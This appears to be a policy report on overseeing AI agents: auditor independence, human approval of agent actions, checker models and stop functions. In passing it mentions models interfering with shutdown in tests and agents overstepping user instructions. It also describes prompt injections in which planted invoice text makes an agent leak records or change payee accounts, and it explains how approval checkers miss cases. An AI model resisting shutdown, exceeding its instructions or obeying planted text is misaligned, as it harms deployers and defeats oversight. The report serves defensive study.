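Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required manufacturers to hire a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which audited its quality system for over a decade. TÜV announced its visits in advance and did not test the implants, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported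 unusually many ruptures.

The EU's new rules for medical devices require notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, and national authorities now examine the notified bodies more strictly. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body. Under the EU AI Act, providers of biometric systems that need an outside check can likewise generally choose any notified body approved for the job.

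### The Gujarat experiment

These failures do not prove that a different payment system would have prevented them. The best evidence on that question comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law already required these factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. The researchers and the state's pollution regulator left about half of the factories under the old system and made four changes for the others:

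- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover a careful audit.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of factories, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust from chimneys), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good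 ones.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear a heavy penalty, made the largest cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the re-checks. Chimney dust is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI agent, because two evaluators may disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour. The lesson therefore applies most directly to facts that a second team can check, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or how often an agent pays forged invoices.

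### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. The auditor may not sell the same client some other services, including bookkeeping and financial software design. The partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

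The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB can fine an auditor or bar it from auditing listed companies. Companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects to renew a contract.

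There is good evidence that inspections help. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors the PCAOB could not inspect because their home governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors who faced inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that over 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and that they were, on average, worse than those that stayed.

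The evidence for rotating partners is weaker. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look.

Small companies bore the highest costs relative to their size. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. Iliev (2010) studied the Act's rule on internal controls, which at first exempted companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. He found that the rule made companies report their profits more cautiously but reduced the market value of small ones. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the requirement to have an auditor check those controls.

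Inspectors can also have conflicts of interest. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so that its staff could improve the paperwork in advance. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million. An AI regulator that re-checks audits would have to keep secret which ones it plans to check, including from any of its own staff who hope to work for an auditor.

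### California's two laws

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Many descriptions of the law are out of date. A July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), describes a state commission that would have set both minimum and advanced safety standards, but the legislature later dropped the commission.

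SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the system voluntary. A developer's main legal reason to get an audit is that a court may consider it if someone sues over harm from the developer's AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

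An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule bans a bonus for a clean report, but it does not address the more common problem of a company paying the full fee for a critical report and then not hiring that auditor again.

The other law, AB 1405, applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit must first register with the state, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not examine its own work, so a consultancy that designed a developer's safety controls could not later audit them. An auditor must also tell the client what it did not examine and where it lacked access, and keep its evidence for ten years.

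AB 1405 also restricts moves between auditors and their clients. An auditor's employee may not negotiate for a job with a client while working on its audit. Someone who worked for the client and had a major role in the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The legislature removed this rule, so an evaluator could start discussing a job with a developer right after finishing a favourable report on it.

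To register, an auditor submits its contact details, certifications and working methods, and pays a fee. The law requires auditors to be competent, but registration does not test this, and the state has no duty to inspect their work. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate and remove the auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. In Gujarat, few people outside the factories could have known that the readings were false until the engineers measured again, so a system that relies on complaints would probably have missed most of the false readings.

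### The federal bills and Virginia's study

Two federal proposals go further, although neither had become law by December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license IVOs, and that large frontier developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year. The auditors would check whether the developer complies with the law and whether its safety measures are adequate. These provisions would expire after three years, leaving new audit firms little time to recover their startup costs.

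The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Obernolte's later bill, would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, much like the one Illinois will require. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, would have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's protections were good enough, including for models that only the company's own staff used.

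Several parts of the bill would reduce the developer's influence. The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay or suppress it. The department could order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. This is similar to Gujarat's re-checks, except that the bill does not require a regular sample. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

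The department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had not made them. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to report weaknesses, but also a reason to protect itself by reporting every conceivable one, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

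| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, for very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company, if it wants one | The company | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The company, at market rates and regardless of the result | The company, a reasonable fee | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written |
| What does the auditor need? | State designation, based on skill and independence | Registration | A federal licence, based on independence and methods |
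| Who re-checks its work? | Nobody is obliged to | The state may investigate complaints | The Commerce Department may order another assessment |
| What liability does it face? | None merely for departing from a standard | Possible referral to the attorney general | Immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes |
| Why could it lose its status? | Poor work, conflicts, false statements or weak cybersecurity | Any violation of the law | Similar grounds, and also missing a serious weakness |

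The immunity is the most debatable part of the bill. If a model assessed by an IVO caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for deaths or serious injuries, and would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, one disaster with billions of dollars in damage could bankrupt any evaluator, and few would enter the market. But full immunity for carelessness removes the useful threat of being sued. In 2021, a French appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in the PIP case, which gave notified bodies elsewhere a reason to be careful. A cap on damages, perhaps several times the audit fee, would keep some of the threat while letting auditors buy insurance.

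Virginia has so far only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what it would cost. The commission also had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist.

### What a better system would change

None of these designs stops the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor, which was the central change in Gujarat. Gujarat's system would be fairly cheap for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $1 million levy would be 0.03% of that. The regulator could pay auditors from the levy, assign them from a list of qualified candidates and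 have its own staff repeat part of the work. With five developers and two reports a year from each, re-checking a fifth would mean examining two reports a year.

Developers could reasonably object that each change of auditor exposes their secrets to more people. Longer terms would reduce this risk. For example, an auditor might serve a single, non-renewable three-year term, so it would have no next contract to protect. A government could also send a hostile auditor to a developer it is in a dispute with. A random draw would help here too, because neither side could choose the auditor.

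An unpaid auditor can still depend on the developer for access. METR works without payment, but a developer that disliked its reports could withdraw its access. A legal right of access, which the FRONTIER Act would give to IVOs, therefore matters as much as who pays the auditor.

A national system of assigned auditors would be excessive for the invoice agent. The invoice firm can avoid much of the conflict of interest by commissioning its own small audit, because an accountant working for the buyer has no reason to protect the seller. Several small buyers could share the cost of one test through a trade association.

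### Too few auditors, and auditors with something to sell

Strict rules on independence work only if enough independent auditors exist. After the PIP scandal, the EU made notified bodies reapply under the new rules. Several dozen had worked under the old system, but only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in 2021. Device makers faced long queues, and the EU later gave them until 2027 or 2028 to get many existing products recertified.

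AI could face a worse shortage, because those who can evaluate a frontier model are often the people developers most want to hire. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains very difficult to design tests that measure what assessors want to know. The FRONTIER Act would allow for a slow start by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with capacity to take on a client. The GAO would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs. But if only one or two qualified, a developer would have little choice, and the department might hesitate to revoke a licence because nobody could take over the work.

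Accounting firms could fill some of the gap. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Accountants know how to check records and controls, but few can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, argues that audits need both kinds of expertise. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she describes a joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. A similar product would suit the seller of the invoice agent.

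Desai also criticises the voluntary accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026, because it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them or what independence requires. The criticism is fair, but Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if the government or customers began to demand them. Similarly, the chief executive of BABL AI, an AI audit company, testified in favour of an early version of AB 1405. Registration and accreditation can keep out bad auditors, but they can also protect established ones from cheaper or stricter competitors. Lawmakers should ask whether a proposed qualification predicts better audits, which re-checks could measure, or only matches what existing firms have.

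### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also need employees to answer their questions frankly. In early October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised doubts about whether employees could safely do this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

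OpenAI blamed a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

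The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They say that Balesni had senior support for his contacts with other companies about keeping AI models monitorable, and that he removed sensitive details from what he shared.

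Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. The letter says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. It says she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the letter gives only the researchers' side. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works with an auditor. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other staff from talking to auditors. If employees believe a colleague lost his job for talking to an auditor in the wrong way, and nobody has explained the right way, their safest course is to say as little as possible.

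The letter expressed concern that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors in November, so it did not end that work. It gave assessors narrower access than Altman had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

Current rules would not have settled the dispute. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report that the auditor has broken the law, but not a developer's employees who speak to the auditor. The Great American AI Act draft would protect developers' staff who report violations of federal AI law, but an employee who tells an auditor that a test was weak may not be reporting a violation. A law on audits should therefore protect truthful answers to an auditor's questions and let the auditor interview staff without their managers present. The developer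 and the auditor should also agree in writing, before the audit begins, which information staff may share and through which channel. Clear rules would make it easier for OpenAI, or an employee in Korbak's position, to prove whether there had been a breach.

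## Human approval of an agent's actions

Auditors examine an agent at intervals, so between audits the deployer's staff have to catch its mistakes. They usually do this by making the agent ask a person for approval before it acts. In experiments and in everyday use, people approve many requests they should refuse, and they become less careful as the number of requests grows. Approval works best for a few important actions, with automatic checks on the rest.

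### Four forms of control

| Form | What the clerk sees | Time to decide | If the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each step | Every payment, email and change to a record | No limit; the agent waits | The agent does nothing, and unpaid invoices pile up |
| Consent to listed actions | Only certain actions, such as payments to new accounts | No limit for those actions | Listed actions wait; all others go ahead |
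| Plan review | What the agent intends to do, before it starts | Until the work is due to begin | The agent does not start |
| Live monitoring | A running log, with alerts | 2.88 seconds on average before the next payment | The agent carries on |

If no one responds to an agent's request, the agent cannot take an action that requires consent, but it can take one that is only monitored. A deployer can set a time limit after which an unanswered request counts as approved, which in effect turns consent into monitoring.

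A plan is quick to read, but the agent may depart from it. If text planted in an invoice changes a supplier's account number at midday, the change will not appear in the plan a clerk approved that morning. The firm would need software that compares each action with the plan and pauses the agent when they differ.

Many users combine several forms. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents and found that 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Many also wanted the agent to pause on its own, for example before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) or when its instructions were ambiguous (57%).

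### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
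- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

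The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Neither article limits how many decisions one person may review in an hour, sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or lists the actions for which an agent needs consent. Nannini and colleagues conclude that, outside biometric identification, approval in advance is necessary only if the provider's risk assessment shows that reviewing actions afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk. That is most likely for irreversible actions, such as payments. But the relevant risks are to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company's loss of its own money might not count.

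Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and reverse what it does, which is often unrealistic. They also find no clear duty on deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. The second point is debatable, because Article 26 lets deployers organise their resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests they are expected to do so.

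One response is to set more of the limits before the agent starts work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14, but leaves open whether the provider or the deployer should be responsible for it. Without a clear answer, the overseer may be blamed instead. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis warning that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that job could realistically have prevented.

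### Automation bias in aviation and medicine

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. On six occasions the aid failed to point out an event shown on the instruments. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the instruments were reliable.

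Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

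*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms and identifies two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for them. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. Boeing would have benefited from such a rule when it relied on 737 MAX pilots to react quickly. Green's work mainly concerns algorithms that advise officials, and agents are probably harder to oversee because they act by themselves and much faster.

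### How users of coding agents approve requests

Coding agents provide the best recent data because millions of people use them and many of these agents ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they read plans more carefully.

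Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not protecting their own projects, so people guarding their own systems might do better. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automatic alternative. These caveats less easily explain the decline within a session.

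Many users switch approval off. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start without permission checks. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, so some of them had probably moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent.

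*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people more careful. Among developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which was necessary because heavy users may hear about more problems. Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias may therefore achieve little by itself.

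### What the approval screen shows

A request for approval can look harmless because the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a clerk who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

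The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

| The screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
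| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. It is uncertain whether the last screen was better than the plain log, because the plausible range for the difference includes zero. Half of all requests in the test were unsafe, and even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of those.

"Pay €18,400 to a regular supplier" is a poor approval request for the invoice agent to send. A better one would add that the supplier's account number changed yesterday because of an email attachment, and that nobody has phoned to confirm the change.

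### Reviewing 10,000 payments

Reviewing all 10,000 payments at three minutes each would take 500 hours a day, the work of more than 62 full-time clerks. If clerks review only the 200 payments (2%) that software ranks as riskiest, the work takes 10 hours a day.

Suppose that 20 of the day's payments are bad and that the filter places 16 of them among the 200. The table shows how many the clerks would stop at different levels of care. The 45% and 75% rates are close to those for the worst and best screens in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and the 14% rate is close to the one in Anthropic's.

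| Payments reviewed | Hours | Bad payments among them | Share the clerks catch | Bad payments stopped | Bad payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 45% | 9 | 11 |
| Riskiest 200 | 10 | 16 | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Riskiest 200 | 10 | 16 | 75% | 12 | 8 |
| Riskiest 200 | 10 | 16 | 45% | About 7 | About 13 |
| Riskiest 200 | 10 | 16 | 14% | About 2 | About 18 |

Alert clerks with a decent filter stop more bad payments in 10 hours than inattentive clerks do in 500. But even perfect clerks can't stop the four bad payments the filter misses. To estimate how many it misses, the firm could check a random 100 of the other 9,800 payments each day. This would take another five hours and turn up a bad payment only about once every 25 working days, so the firm would need months to notice that its filter had got worse.

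Clerks also reject good payments. If they refused 14% of the 184 good ones in the pile, as participants did with the best screen, about 26 suppliers a day would wait for their money.

### Fewer requests and planted errors

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval only when an action is large or hard to undo, much as Dayos did in Singapore's example. Nannini and colleagues add that the agent should keep working on anything that does not depend on the held action, so that one disputed invoice does not delay the rest. They also describe a rule of thumb from Spain's data protection authority that an agent without human oversight should not combine reading untrusted material, accessing sensitive data, and taking actions that affect people. The invoice agent does all three whenever it pays an individual. The firm could avoid the third by letting the agent only draft payments and having ordinary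 software send those that go to known accounts.

As with any payment limit, the software has to add up payments to the same account, or a thief could split a large sum into small invoices. A list of important actions also misses harm that builds up over several ordinary steps, as in the auditor example.

Reviewers who rarely see an error become worse at spotting one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred contained a tool. Airport security software therefore inserts fake images of weapons into real baggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch.

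The firm could add five fake bad invoices to the 200 its clerks review each day, which would take them an extra 15 minutes a day. After 20 working days, it would have 100 results. If the clerks had caught 75 of the fakes, their true detection rate would probably be between 66% and 82%. The firm would have to block the fakes from payment and keep changing them, since clerks would soon recognise a repeated pattern. A good score on crude forgeries would also be weak evidence that clerks would catch a clever one.

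### A second AI as first reader

Another AI model can read every request and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a three-tier system. It allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project. A checking model reviews all other actions. This model receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the documents the agent reads, which could contain planted commands. If the checking model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person, or ends the task if nobody is available.

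In Anthropic's early tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

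A payment checker with the early error rates would flag about 17 of the 20 bad payments, along with 40 good ones, and a clerk could review all 57 in under three hours. These rates come from coding, so the firm would have to measure its own. The checker also needs information about what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that AI approvers that read only the text of commands prevented little harm, while one that also received a report of the commands' effects did much better.

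### Proof at the point of action

A clerk or a checking model judges whether a payment looks right. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that an agent should instead have to prove certain facts before it can act, just as a doctor needs a valid licence to prescribe a controlled drug. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks a control program for permission to make a particular payment. The program issues a unique reference number and a list of the evidence it needs.
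2. The agent collects a signed statement from each independent source. The order system confirms the amount, the warehouse confirms the delivery, and the bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier.
3. The program checks that every signature is genuine, that every statement carries the right reference number, and that none has expired.
4. If the evidence satisfies a fixed rule, the program makes the payment or gives the agent permission for that payment only. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision in a tamper-resistant log.

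The agent can't forge the statements because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. It might accept a supplier's false new account details from a poisoned attachment, but the bank would not confirm them. Accounts departments have long compared invoices with orders and delivery notes, and since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number. Much of the evidence therefore already exists. However, Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept and warns that collecting the evidence may cost too much for routine actions.

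The method has other limits. A source can be wrong, or someone can steal its key. Facts can change between the check and the payment, so statements have to expire quickly. Someone must also decide which actions need proof and write a sensible rule. The program cannot check whether the agent is doing what its user wanted, and an agent could still cause harm through a series of steps that each pass the checks. But for payments, the method is a better main safeguard than a clerk's approval because fatigue doesn't affect it. Clerks could then spend their time on payments that fail a check.

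### An outsider's right to reach a person

All these controls protect the firm that runs the agent. A supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejects, or a customer it refuses credit, never sees an approval screen. They need a separate right to contact a person who can change the result.

The best-known precedent is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A company can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee took part in the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) warns that a person who takes part only as a formality may protect people less than a supervisor who can intervene.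 In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 covers only individuals, so it would not help a supplier that is a company.

The rule is stronger in consumer finance. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower has a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee was also involved. The borrower can get a clear explanation, respond to it and have the lender review its decision.

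American credit card law sets useful deadlines for resolving disputes, but it doesn't give customers the right to have a person review them. If a customer disputes a charge in writing before the deadline, the card issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The issuer may not try to collect the disputed amount until the dispute is resolved.

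A rule for agents could combine these features. Every rejection would include a way to contact someone who could reverse the decision and had not approved it. That person would have a deadline, and the firm could not penalise the outsider in the meantime. The firm would also have to provide enough staff. Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, has observed that human reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases. If 20 suppliers a day disputed a rejection and each case took 15 minutes, the invoice firm would need five hours of reviewers' time a day.

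## Stopping an agent and reversing its actions

Approval checkpoints and automatic checks let some bad actions through, so a deployer also needs a way to stop an agent that is already doing harm. A stop function has to end the agent's work, withdraw its access and deal with any unfinished tasks. Stock markets have required such controls for automated trading for years, and the broker Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows what can happen without them. For payments, a cap on the total or a delay before the money leaves can protect a firm better than reacting quickly.

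### The six steps of a stop

1. **Detect the trouble.** An automatic alert, a supplier's complaint or a clerk reading the log reveals that something is wrong.
2. **Decide.** Someone with authority orders the stop, or software does so under a rule set in advance.
3. **Halt the agent and its copies.** This includes any helper agents it has started and any scheduled job that would start it again.
4. **Withdraw its credentials.** A login issued earlier may keep working until it expires, so the bank and the accounting system must also refuse requests from the agent's account.
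5. **Deal with half-finished actions.** Payments waiting in the bank's queue will still go out unless someone cancels them.
6. **Preserve the records.** Staff copy the logs, the agent's memory and the documents it read before anyone repairs or restarts it.

If the firm isn't sure it has found every copy, it should withdraw the credentials first, because a missed copy without a bank login can't make payments. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the stop function must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

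The fifth step is easy to overlook. If the invoice agent is stopped after it sends a payment but before it marks the invoice as paid, it will pay the invoice again when the firm restarts it. To prevent this, the firm can give each invoice a unique payment reference and have the payment software reject any reference it has already used.

### Who can stop an agent

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, explain that a model can be stopped at many levels, from the chips that run it to the networks that carry its messages. The company that controls a given level may not be the developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

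| Who | What it can stop | Who else may lose service |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agent | Its own staff and suppliers |
| Bank or other connected service | The agent's actions in that service | Usually nobody |
| Developer | One customer's access, or the model for everyone | Every firm that uses the model |
| Hosting company | The machines that run the agent or model | Other customers on those machines |
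| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it order others to stop | Depends on the order |

The deployer should always have a stop function, because the deployer is usually the first to see the damage and can stop the agent while disrupting the fewest people. The developer may have to act when the same fault affects many customers. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that several companies may have to act together if an agent has escaped from a test without its operator's knowledge. Whoever orders the stop then needs to know where the incident started, which control would end it with the least disruption, who owns that control, and how to check that it worked.

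Broad stops can be very disruptive. The US restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026 targeted only foreign nationals, but every user lost access.

The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. This power would apply when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, Rozen reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). Its scope would depend largely on the meaning of "risky", since most of the mistakes models make are unintended. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of its session, according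 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but it had not become law by early December.

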